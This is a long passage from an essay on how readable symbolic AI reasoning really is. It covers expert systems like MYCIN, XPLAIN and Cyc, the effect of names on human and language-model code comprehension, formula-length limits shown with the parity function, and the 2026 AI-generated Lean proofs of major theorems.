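Recovering all this took many hours of conversation with the people who wrote the original rules, but gaps remained. Some of NEOMYCIN's meta-rules still run in an arbitrary order because Clancey had no theory for ranking them. The reasons for the medical rules were also missing. A small demonstration program supplied some of them by matching 40 meningitis rules to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. In its explanation, alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and weakens the patient's defences.

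Clancey noticed only later that making knowledge explicit has drawbacks. "Ask the general question first" is a loose instruction that applies almost anywhere. If an engineer replaces it with the exact conditions in which it is a good idea, such as when time is short and the finding is rare, the program needs data on how rare each finding is and whether time is short. It will also no longer apply the advice in situations the engineer didn't anticipate.

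Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, addressed the problem of missing reasons. The test case was a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. An older version of the program could translate its own code into English. For example, it would report that it set the "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75 if the patient's serum calcium was above 10 or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously. This described the code accurately but left out what calcium has to do with the heart. Swartout compares such a program to someone who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer had used the reason to write the code but had not recorded it.

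XPLAIN keeps the reason for each step because it writes the dosing program itself. It starts from a model of causes and effects in the body and a set of general principles of treatment. One principle is, roughly, that if a finding and a drug both increase the same risk, the dose should be lower when the finding is present. XPLAIN searches the causal model for findings that fit this principle, identifies high calcium and low potassium, writes a step for each, and stores the match that led to it. A physician who questions why the program asks for the potassium level learns that low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over its pacing, which can lead to a dangerous arrhythmia called ventricular fibrillation. Digitalis has the same effect, so the program reduces the dose when potassium is low.

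This is a much better answer, and XPLAIN can give one like it for any step it derives from its principles. But the developer has to supply any numerical weights the program needs, so a physician can find out why the dose should fall but not why it should fall by that much. XPLAIN also does not deal with questions about what a program's words mean. Swartout had heard some of these in 1979, when he watched medical students and fellows use the older program. One of them could not tell whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but unchanging.

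### Cyc's formulas and the modules that replace them

MYCIN and the digitalis program each covered a small part of medicine, whereas Cyc covers everyday life. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* (2021) reports more than 25 million formulas involving about 1.5 million concepts. In *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Liu, who considers the project a failure, counts about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce.

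People wrote these assertions in CycL, a language that includes first-order logic and also allows statements about other statements. For example, `(genls Dog PartiallyTangible)` means that every dog is at least partly physical. Most assertions are true only by default. `(relationAllExistsCount Dog anatomicalPart Leg 4)` means that dogs have four legs, but a fact about a particular dog can override it. Every assertion also belongs to a context, such as one expert's opinions or normal physical conditions on Earth. Assertions within a context have to be consistent, but two contexts may contradict each other, so the reader of a trace also needs to know which context each formula came from.

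Cyc stores its knowledge twice. One copy is in the uniform language that users see, and the other is in several different languages and data structures that make particular kinds of inference fast (Yuret, 1997, *Epistemological level / heuristic level distinction*). Specialised modules work on the second copy. Lenat and Marcus report that there were 20 of them in 1989 and over 1,100 in 2023. They range from narrow modules, such as one that balances chemical equations, to very general ones. For example, about a dozen links connect `Dog` to `PartiallyTangible`, through canines, mammals, animals and so on. One module has already computed everything that such chains connect, so it can confirm that dogs are partially tangible by looking up a single entry.

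For a long time Cyc also had a general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any problem directly from the CycL formulas. It was so slow that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row. Lenat says in a footnote that Cycorp quietly switched it off around 2013, and that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

So the readable formulas determine what Cyc should conclude, while the modules derive the conclusions. The modules are still very different from a neural network. Yuret points out that their data structures are symbolic and that they still perform deduction, and a programmer could presumably read any one of them. But someone who reads only the CycL formulas has not read the modules that carry out the reasoning.

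### Certificates and records

Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc produces a complete, auditable, step-by-step trace of each argument, with the source of every fact and rule. The trace could be a certificate, which is a series of steps that is enough to establish the conclusion and that anyone can check, or it could be a record of what the system did to get there. The two are the same for `smiles(Tom)`, but for the dog the certificate has about a dozen links and the record has one look-up. Stephen Reed of Cycorp described the same arrangement in 2002. Cyc holds the relations between classes as a graph, and it explains that a dog has fur because dogs are mammals and mammals have fur.

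To check whether the conclusion follows, a reader needs only a certificate, even if a neural network chose the steps. Asking for a certificate could even expose a fault in Cyc's stored table, because the system couldn't produce the links for a connection that the formulas don't support.

A certificate is a much weaker guide to how the system will behave next time. Suppose a program guesses that Tom is smiling, based only on the fact that most people in its photographs are, and then searches for a derivation to go with the guess. It will find the three steps from the worked example, all of which will pass the checker. If `sees(Tom, Mia)` is then deleted, the derivation no longer works, but the program still makes the same guess. Someone who took the certificate as a record of how the program reached its answer would have wrongly expected the guess to change.

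Negative answers are difficult to certify. Cyc may answer that one thing is not located in another because the table has no entry for the pair, in which case there is no chain of links to show. In Reed's example, Cyc denies that plants have fur because plants are not animals and the only things with fur in its knowledge base are animals. The second reason is a claim about the whole knowledge base, so a reader can't check it by looking at a few formulas.

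A certificate need not include the search that produced it, and even a record may omit most of that search. In Cyc, the modules that could help with a problem estimate how long they will take. The system picks one or two and interrupts any that overrun. Cycorp estimates that Cyc spends 9% of its time on rules about whether to change tactics, and another 1% on rules about whether to change its whole strategy. These decisions can determine which argument Cyc finds, or whether it finds one, but they are not steps in the argument. Clancey gives a starker example in MOLGEN, a program that planned genetics experiments. Its designer gave each operation a numerical priority so that the program would look for differences first, then sketch a plan, then refine it. The only explanation available for why one task came first was that its number was higher.

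The conclusion can also depend on numbers. In the MYCIN consultation above, *E. coli* finished with a certainty of 0.74 and *Bacteroides* with 0.7. Scott and colleagues show how *E. coli* reached that figure. The physician had suggested it at 0.3, and three rules raised the running total to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74. The trace shows this arithmetic but doesn't explain why the weights were chosen. Clancey explains that a weight reflects both probability and how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing a treatment, so a high weight may mean that the organism is likely or that missing it would be dangerous. Readers can't separate the two from the trace, and the difference could matter when the gap is only 0.04.

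Rejected alternatives are the easiest part of a search to keep, and MYCIN kept them. A physician could ask whether it had considered steroids and learn that Rule 543 would have used information about steroid use, but that MYCIN had already concluded from Rule 395 that the patient was not taking any. Cyc looks for arguments on both sides of a question, discards those that contradict themselves and weighs the rest. When a line of reasoning reaches distant contexts and runs into a contradiction, Cyc treats that as a sign to stop pursuing it. It then shows the user a few key steps, and the user can ask for more detail. If the explanation contains no argument against the conclusion, there may have been none, or Cyc may have stopped before finding one.

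## How much of the meaning lies in the names

Physicians understood MYCIN's explanations because they already knew what "meningitis" and "alcoholic" meant. The program would have given the same advice with a random string in place of every medical term, just as Tom's derivation would still hold if `loves` were renamed. Someone reading a trace can therefore easily mistake their own knowledge for the system's.

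### The same model with and without its labels

A well-known diagram from Judea Pearl's work on causality shows how a pavement becomes slippery. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, uses it to show how much the labels contribute. Here is a smaller version, without the season and with invented numbers:

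```
P(rain)      = 0.2
P(sprinkler) = 0.5
wet          = rain or sprinkler
slippery     = wet
```

The probabilities in this example agree with common sense. Rain and the sprinkler are independent. The pavement stays dry only if it doesn't rain and the sprinkler is off, which has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it is wet with probability 0.6. If it is wet, the probability that it rained rises from 0.2 to 0.2 / 0.6, or one in three. If we then learn that the sprinkler is on, the probability of rain falls back to 0.2, because the sprinkler is enough to explain the water.

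Now replace every label with a random string:

```
P(k7q) = 0.2
P(vz2) = 0.5
m4x    = k7q or vz2
b9t    = m4x
```

Given `m4x`, the probability of `k7q` is 1/3, and given `vz2` as well, it is 1/5. A program would go through the same steps and get the same numbers with meaningful names. A patient reader can still predict every output, but names like `b9t` leave no way to object to the model's assumptions. With meaningful names, someone who knows about pavements could point out that ice is slippery without being wet, or that few people run a sprinkler in the rain, so rain and the sprinkler are not independent.

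The structure does not even reveal the subject. Wentworth notes that the full diagram would fit sleep equally well: the season affects room temperature and exercise, both affect how well someone sleeps, and sleep affects the next day's work. Sometimes the structure does not distinguish between two parts of the same subject. If rain and sprinkler both had probability 0.5, swapping their names would produce exactly the same model, so nothing else in the model would show which was which.

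### From McDermott's warning to Wentworth's argument

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers about flattering names in their own programs. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* explains the problem as giving parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL without evidence that they do what the words mean. McDermott's remedy was to call the procedure something like G0034 and see whether its author could still convince anyone that it understood anything. (The paper ridicules three bad habits, and Jocelyn Ireson-Paine notes that McDermott admits to having them all.)

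UNDERSTAND is a claim about what a procedure can do, which people can test by watching it work. The label `rain` is a claim about what a symbol stands for, and Wentworth's argument concerns labels of this kind. It has three premises:

1. The labels have no effect on what the system does.

2. Interpretability means connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world.

3. People are no better at checking this connection for a node labelled "tree" than for a neuron that seems to respond to trees.

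If all three are true, models built from logic or probability only look more interpretable than neural networks. Wentworth adds that deep learning's lead could be called lucky, because unlabelled neurons at least make it obvious how little people know.

The labels have no effect in the rain model, or in any program that only tests whether two symbols are the same. But they can have a large effect if a language model is part of the system, because its output depends on the words in its input.

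Interpretability involves more than connecting parts to the world. The model with random strings still passes Lipton's test of simulatability, since a person can work through every step. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives a better example. Suppose researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out a known method of inference on a large Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, like the rain model. That would be great progress even if nobody knew what the variables stood for, and anyone who builds a Bayes net directly has this knowledge from the start. Wentworth partly accepted the point, but replied that a neural network and a Bayes net are both circuits, and both limit which parts can directly affect which. Even so, knowing the method of inference helps by narrowing down where a fault could be.

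Whether a labelled node is as hard to check as a neuron depends on where the node came from. Suppose an engineer puts a moisture sensor in the pavement and writes a line of code that makes `wet` true when the reading passes a threshold. Anyone can read that line and see what turns `wet` on, so the symbol is grounded by construction. It is grounded only in the sensor's reading, however, and a broken wire could make `wet` false in a downpour. Programmers also sometimes change what a variable holds without renaming it, but people can find such faults by comparing the name with the line that sets it.

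Nobody can write a short definition of a tree in terms of pixels, so an engineer who wants a `tree` node has to train a network to supply it. In that case, Wentworth is right that the label proves nothing. Cyc's `Dog` has no sensor at all. The person who types in a question decides which animals count as dogs, so people who understand the English word connect the symbol to the world.

Another commenter objected that neural networks are hard to read because they are learned. A network would be readable too if a designer chose a meaning for every neuron and set the weights to match, while a Bayes net learned from data would have no labels until somebody added them. Wentworth conceded that a probabilistic model could be easier to interpret than a neural network for the same system, but regarded this as a difference of degree. A researcher in probabilistic programming argued that some large models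 written by people, including the Unity game engine and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz, are much easier to interpret than learned neural networks, even if no one person can understand the whole of one. The researcher admitted that methods for getting a program to write such models were at a very early stage.

Wentworth's argument is therefore strong against learned models that are labelled after training, and weak against hand-built models with simple inputs. A label on a learned model is still useful as a hypothesis to test, but it is a mistake to treat it as a test result.

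### Predicates that a program invents

In inductive logic programming, a program receives background facts, examples of a concept and counterexamples, and searches for rules that fit the examples but not the counterexamples. When its vocabulary lacks a useful concept, it may create a new predicate, which researchers call predicate invention. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a program that has to learn `grandparent` and knows only `mother` and `father`:

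```
mother(x, y)            → inv(x, y)
father(x, y)            → inv(x, y)
inv(x, y) and inv(y, z) → grandparent(x, z)
```

Without `inv`, the program would need four rules for `grandparent`, one for each combination of mother and father, and eight for `great-grandparent`. With it, each concept needs one rule, plus the two shared rules that define `inv`. A person quickly recognises `inv` as "parent". This name is safe because the two rules define `inv` completely and could replace it wherever it appears, so the name is accurate if `mother` and `father` are.

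A name can also imply more than the rules support. Gentili and colleagues describe a probabilistic program that predicts which professors advise which students, using an invented predicate called `r_1_1`. If two people wrote a publication together as part of a project, the program gives a 20% chance that `r_1_1` holds between them and the project. Gentili and colleagues suggest renaming it "collaborated on". But two people who published together from a project almost certainly did collaborate on it, so 20% would be far too low under this name. The program learned its probabilities to predict advisers, and whatever `r_1_1` stands for, it must be rarer than collaboration.

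Gentili and colleagues asked seven language models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, to name placeholder predicates in small sets of rules. All seven found an acceptable name for the predicate meaning "coauthors". GPT-4o, o3-mini and Command R+ named every predicate in a set of family relationships, and two smaller models named none. In another program, a placeholder predicate covered a single step along a road or a one-way street. GPT-5 called it `direct_connection` and Command R+ called it `is_connected`. Gentili and colleagues accept both, but a reader could easily think `is_connected` includes journeys of several steps, which the program covers with a separate predicate, `reachable`.

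These names are easy to judge because everyone knows about families and roads. Gentili and colleagues also tried a set of chemistry rules with 24 unnamed predicates, but could not tell whether the suggested names were right. Fourteen people scored names for the simpler rules, but they did not score the chemistry names, which needed an expert. A program that discovers something new is likely to create the same difficulty, because people have no existing concept to compare its predicate with.

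*ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to invent the predicates as well as name them. The task was to learn nine kinds of poker hand, such as a pair or a flush, from examples. A conventional learner on its own learned none of them when the cards had no fixed positions. With predicates from a language model, it found the correct rule in 58% of trials. This rose to 73% when the language model criticised its own suggestions, and to 80% when Prolog ran each definition on examples and returned the results for revision.

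Prolog checks whether a definition runs and which examples it fits. It would give the same results whether the language model named its predicate `same_colour` or `banana`. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes predicate invention by language models as a research programme, not a finished result, and requires proposed predicates to be tested by logical checks and ultimately by experiments. Logical checks can show that a predicate helps explain the examples, but whether its name fits also depends on what the data are about.

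In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, misleading names hid the subject of the data better than blank names did. To stop models from using what they knew about poker, the researchers presented each hand as a train, each card as a car, each suit as a shape and each rank as a load number. Asked what the data described, a model consistently answered that it was a classic puzzle about trains. When the researchers used blank names such as X1 and X2, the model immediately recognised poker. An invented predicate's name can be no better grounded than the names in its definition. For example, a predicate called `same_shape` would describe the trains correctly, although it would actually pick out cards of the same suit.

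Some useful concepts may also have no short English name. One of Wentworth's commenters asked how anyone would automatically label the intuitions that the physicist Edward Witten uses when thinking about mathematics.

### What happens when people read renamed code

Computer programs are a good place to measure how much readers rely on names. Programmers choose the identifiers (the names of variables and functions), and in most cases the computer runs the program in the same way whatever they are. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, asked 72 professional developers to find defects in 15-line functions whose identifiers were words, abbreviations or single letters. The developers were on average 19% faster with words, and abbreviations were not significantly better than letters. One line from a login function shows why words might help:

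```
return u == u1 and p == u1
return username == user and password == user
```

The two lines have the same structure. The second is clearly wrong because it compares a password with a user name, but the first could be what the programmer intended. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (2018) reports a similar result for 88 Java developers, who found such defects about 14% faster with descriptive names. Descriptive names made no difference when the developers looked for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which a reader can spot without knowing what the code is for.

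Bad names can be worse than none. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six functions from popular Java libraries. Some saw the original variable names, while others began with single letters and received the original names in stages. The original names clearly saved time for three of the functions. One of these, which reverses part of a list, took 2.5 to 8 minutes with the original names and 7 to 19 minutes without them.

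For two other functions, the original names led to mistakes. One of them replaces individual characters, using variables called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. Two of the four developers who saw these names from the start wrongly concluded that it replaces one piece of text with another, whereas everyone who started with single-letter names got it right. The samples are tiny, but Avidan and Feitelson did not pick these functions for their bad names and did not realise how bad the names were until the experiment, which suggests that such names are common even in widely used code.

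Names seem to matter less for working out what code does than for judging whether it is right. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science students to predict the outputs of short functions. The students were right 40% of the time with the original variable names, 39% with meaningless ones and 38% with misleading ones. With roughly 120 answers in each condition, these gaps come to only two or three answers. The students averaged 140 seconds on the originals and took about a minute longer on the renamed versions. The experiment probably understates the value of good names, because even the originals had a neutral function name, `myFunct`. *Meaningful Identifier Names* (2017) also reports no significant effect of variable names on how well people could modify code, and notes that a single letter such as `i` can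 have a familiar meaning. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues have run related experiments on logical rules with anonymous predicates.

### Language models as readers

Language models can also depend heavily on names. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to summarise a program for the game Minesweeper. It recognised the game from the original code, but after the researchers changed the names, it described line by line how the program updated a grid and never mentioned a game. Another copy of GPT-4o scored its summaries of a collection of such programs at 87.3 out of 100 with the original names and 58.7 without them. Scores fell only from 73.4 to 70.1 for programming contest solutions, which mostly use very short names anyway.

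Removing names also made the models worse at predicting a program's output, even though the output depends only on the code's structure. On the contest solutions, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 71.2%. *When Names Disappear* attributes the drop to models using familiar names to retrieve memorised patterns from their training instead of working through the program.

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wrong names mislead models. It replaced the names in a function with those from an unrelated function, then asked models to choose between descriptions of the two functions. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) gave several small models the output-prediction tasks that Nguyen and colleagues had given to students. The table shows the share of correct answers in both experiments.

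| Reader | Task | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (Shen and colleagues) | choose a description | 99% | 99% | 76% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (Shen and colleagues) | choose a description | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (Le and colleagues) | predict the output | 64% | 64% | 52% |
| Students (Nguyen and colleagues) | predict the output | 40% | 39% | 38% |

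Meaningless names barely reduced these three models' performance, so missing information alone can't explain the loss from misleading names. The models followed the names even though the code contradicted them. But the effect depends on the task. Shen and colleagues also asked models for the type of a variable, such as number or text, in 317 cases where the surrounding code determined the answer. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, and neither kind of new name had a significant effect.

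The most experienced students did better with misleading names (56%) than with the original ones (40%), and no model showed this pattern. Le and colleagues suggest that experts rely more on structure. That may be true, but the result comes from a small subgroup and could be due to chance.

The models in these experiments are old or small by late-2026 standards, but a stronger one has had the same problem. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it rebuilt readable code from a scrambled version. A language model that translates a symbolic system's traces into English could likewise keep a predicate's misleading name. The reader would then see the wrong word in both the formula and the explanation, and might take the match as confirmation.

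## How long formulas and proofs become

Good names help little when someone has to read 512 rules. The length of a description depends partly on what it describes and partly on the language it is written in, and one simple function is enough to distinguish these two effects.

### The parity function

Ten switches control one hall light, and flipping any switch changes whether the light is on. If the light is off when every switch is down, it is on exactly when an odd number of switches are up. This rule is the parity function, which is true when an odd number of its inputs are true.

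Suppose the language allows only an "or" of "and" terms, so that a formula has to list the cases in which the light is on. With three switches there are four:

```
   (a and not b and not c)
or (not a and b and not c)
or (not a and not b and c)
or (a and b and c)
```

Each term contains three literals (a literal is an input or its negation), and all three are necessary. If a term left out c, flipping the third switch would change the light but leave the term true. Every term must therefore include a literal for every switch, so it covers only one combination. Half of the 2ⁿ combinations are odd, so the formula needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms. Ten switches require 512 terms of 10 literals each, or 5,120 literals in total, and twenty switches require more than ten million literals. A knowledge base like Tom's would need 512 rules to derive `on(light)` directly from ten switches.

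Now let the language define intermediate symbols:

```
p2  = (x1 and not x2) or (not x1 and x2)
p3  = (p2 and not x3) or (not p2 and x3)
...
p10 = (p9 and not x10) or (not p9 and x10)
```

Nine definitions of four literals each make 36 literals, and twenty switches would take only 76. The symbol p10 is true exactly when the light is on. The new version is also easier to understand, because p5 means "an odd number of the first five switches are up" and the other eight symbols follow the same pattern. A reader could check any of the 512 terms against the light without noticing that together they mean that an odd number of switches are up.

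A language with a built-in symbol for "one or the other but not both" needs only 10 literals to express the same function, compared with 5,120 and 36 in the other two versions. All three are exact.

### Why no language is short for most functions

No language can make every function short to write, because there are far more functions than short formulas. With n yes-or-no inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, and a function assigns a yes or a no to each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different functions. That is 16 functions for two inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits, for ten.

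Any written description can be stored as a string of bits, and there are fewer than 2ᵏ strings shorter than k bits. Strings shorter than 1,014 bits can therefore describe fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ functions, which is less than one in a thousand of the 2¹⁰²⁴ Boolean functions of ten inputs. The rest need at least 1,014 bits, while listing the output for every combination of inputs takes 1,024. For thirty inputs, most functions need about a billion bits, or about 134 million characters of text.

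The argument applies to English, Cyc's language, the weights of a neural network and any notation invented in the future. Adding definitions doesn't change the result, since they count towards the length of the description. Claude Shannon used a similar counting argument in 1949 to prove that most functions need very large switching circuits.

One reply to the counting argument is that people have no use for most functions. A typical function's outputs look random, with no pattern to learn and no reason to write them down. The functions people care about have structure, as parity does, and the counting argument doesn't identify any useful function that needs a long formula. This reply seems right to me, though limited.

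A function can have plenty of structure and still have no short formula in a given language, as happens with parity written as an "or" of "and" terms. Between two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but restricted languages have no such limit. How far the reply extends to common sense also depends on how complicated the everyday world is.

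### Definitions as abbreviations

A definition shortens a formula by adding a word to the vocabulary. The last line of the parity example has four literals, but two of them involve p9, which stands for another formula, and so on down to the switches. Replacing every symbol by its definition turns p10 into a formula of 1,534 literals. Some of that length comes from adding the switches one at a time; splitting them into two groups of five, and then splitting each group again, reduces the expanded formula to 112 literals. Forty definitions that each use the previous one twice would expand to more than a trillion symbols.

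Readers have to learn and remember each new symbol, which is worth the trouble if the symbol recurs often or matches an idea they can state in a few words, and `parent` does both. A program that searched only for the shortest set of definitions might choose symbols that save space without matching any such idea, and the result would be compact but very hard to read.

A richer language can shorten the reasoning as well as the formulas. The logician George Boolos gave an extreme case in *A Curious Inference* (1987). In ordinary notation it runs:

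```
f(n, 1)          = 2
f(1, x + 1)      = f(1, x) + 2
f(n + 1, x + 1)  = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
D(1)
if D(x), then D(x + 1)
------------------------------------
D(f(5, 5))
```

The first three lines define a function that grows extremely fast. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2 to the power x, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of four twos is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

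D can be any property that belongs to 1 and, whenever it belongs to a number, also belongs to the next. f(5, 5) then obviously has D, because counting up from 1 eventually reaches it. But first-order logic can generalise only about individual things, here numbers, so it cannot directly express "every number that one can reach by counting". Boolos calculated that a derivation in a standard first-order system would need at least as many symbols as the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos. That is more symbols than there are atoms in the universe, so nobody could write the derivation down.

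Second-order logic can also generalise about properties. Call a number reachable if it has every property that holds of 1 and, whenever it holds of a number, also holds of the next. One such property of n is that f(n, x) is reachable whenever x is. Proving this shows that f(5, 5) is reachable, and since D is also such a property, f(5, 5) has it. The full derivation takes about a page. First-order logic can manage something similar with extra axioms about sets, using sets in place of properties. Levesque and Brachman found that expressive power makes it harder for a program to search for an answer, but Boolos's example shows that it can also make the answer much shorter.

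### A proof of 200 terabytes

Some machine proofs are too long for a person to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem with such a proof. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The problem is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible once 7,825 is included.

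There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers with two colours. The program cut these down to just under a trillion cases and checked them in about two days on 800 processors. The proof filled 200 terabytes, but anyone could rebuild and check it from a published 68-gigabyte compressed version.

Each step in the proof is simple enough for a patient teenager to verify, but the proof doesn't explain why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number. Its language is about as limited as the one that needed 512 terms for parity, so its length alone doesn't rule out a short proof of the theorem in a richer language.

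### The Lean proofs of 2026

Lean is a much richer language. It can generalise about properties, so Boolos's inference has a short proof in it. People and AI systems use Lean to write definitions, statements and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The Lean proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are the best current example of AI reasoning in one formal language. Neural networks wrote them, but every definition and step is in Lean, and anyone can check the result without trusting the network. Each proof shows that the result follows, but not how the network found the proof.

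On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more as it obtained them. Two days later, Actu Alt Plus counted 162 papers with checked proofs in *OpenAI et les maths* (2026). By November 12, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three papers, none with Lean code, over a sign error.

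A paper's Lean code may not check its main result. Buzzard puts the number of theorems with code at 290, and for about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

Probably few people have followed many of these proofs in Lean. Neal McBurnett downloaded all of them and ran the checks. He reports in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) that they passed, adding "not that I understood any of them". OpenAI also published only ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

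The longest Lean proofs of the autumn came from Anthropic. In September one of its models produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of 3 or more. The Lean proof has over 13.4 million lines. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. His *FLT* (2026), also on Xena, reports that compiling the proof on that machine still took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

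*A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) compares the length of the Lean proof with that of the original. This comparison makes formal language look more long-winded than it is, because Wiles could cite earlier results, whereas the Lean proof has to include every result that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard describes the formalised material as thousands of pages of literature.

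The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is longer still, at 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks it is probably longer than all the Lean code that people have ever written. Reading it aloud at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

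A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the hypothesis as Mathlib states it, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reports 175,187 modules and notes that nobody had yet understood the proof.

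Alpöge released no written version, at first because, he said, it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he called that figure a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The real length is 60,000 pages, and Alpöge expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. If he is right, the 17 million lines reflect how the proof was produced more than how long a proof has to be, and are misleading in the same way as the 512 terms for parity.

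### Reading the statement instead

A person who trusts the checkers can skip the proof and read only the statement. This is a great saving, but it still takes care. Here is a plausible attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

```
∀ n x y z : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The upside-down A means "for all", and ℕ is the set of natural numbers. The formula is false because ℕ includes 0 in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard uses almost the same example and says that any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the mistake. Anthropic's version requires the three numbers to be positive.

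Other statements look short only because much of their length is in the definitions they use. Buzzard cites a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement takes a few lines, but to know exactly what it means, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions scattered through more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. These definitions include the 26 sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern.

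Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement has its intended meaning is that Axiom's system proved it, since a garbled definition would probably have made the statement false and therefore unprovable. People normally settle what a statement means before they ask whether it is true, but here the proof is used as evidence of the meaning. This evidence is good for a theorem that mathematicians already believe, but it would be much weaker for a new one, because nobody would know in advance which version ought to be provable.

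The Riemann proof avoids this difficulty because experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis before Alpöge's proof existed. Such vetting is slow. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), by Avigad, Buzzard and five other mathematicians involved with Lean and Mathlib, favours a large effort to formalise mathematics but warns that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage. Bad definitions are an obvious source of such damage, because every later statement that uses one inherits its fault.

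A written proof can differ from the Lean proof that comes with it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem stands, since Lean checked a proof of it, but anyone reading the written proof is following a different argument.

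The match is closer for the Fermat proof. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026), one AI agent compared parts of the code with the papers behind it, and a second checked the first one's report. The code follows the classical strategy, but some intermediate results are narrower than those in the papers, covering only the special curves the proof needs. None of the differences turned out to be a mathematical error. Using agents this way is a practical way to navigate 13 million lines of code, but the user mostly reads reports by other AI systems.

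### The dispute over understanding

Mathematicians disagree about how much it matters that nobody can follow some of these proofs. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 11, 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao (2026), accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using those problems as benchmarks. They regard solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new ideas, which others would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. When a proof comes without an explanation, solving the problem no longer leads to this understanding.

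De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand. By that definition, the Riemann hypothesis still has no proof. But this is a disagreement about the word "proof". The hypothesis is true whichever definition we use, and anyone may now rely on it.

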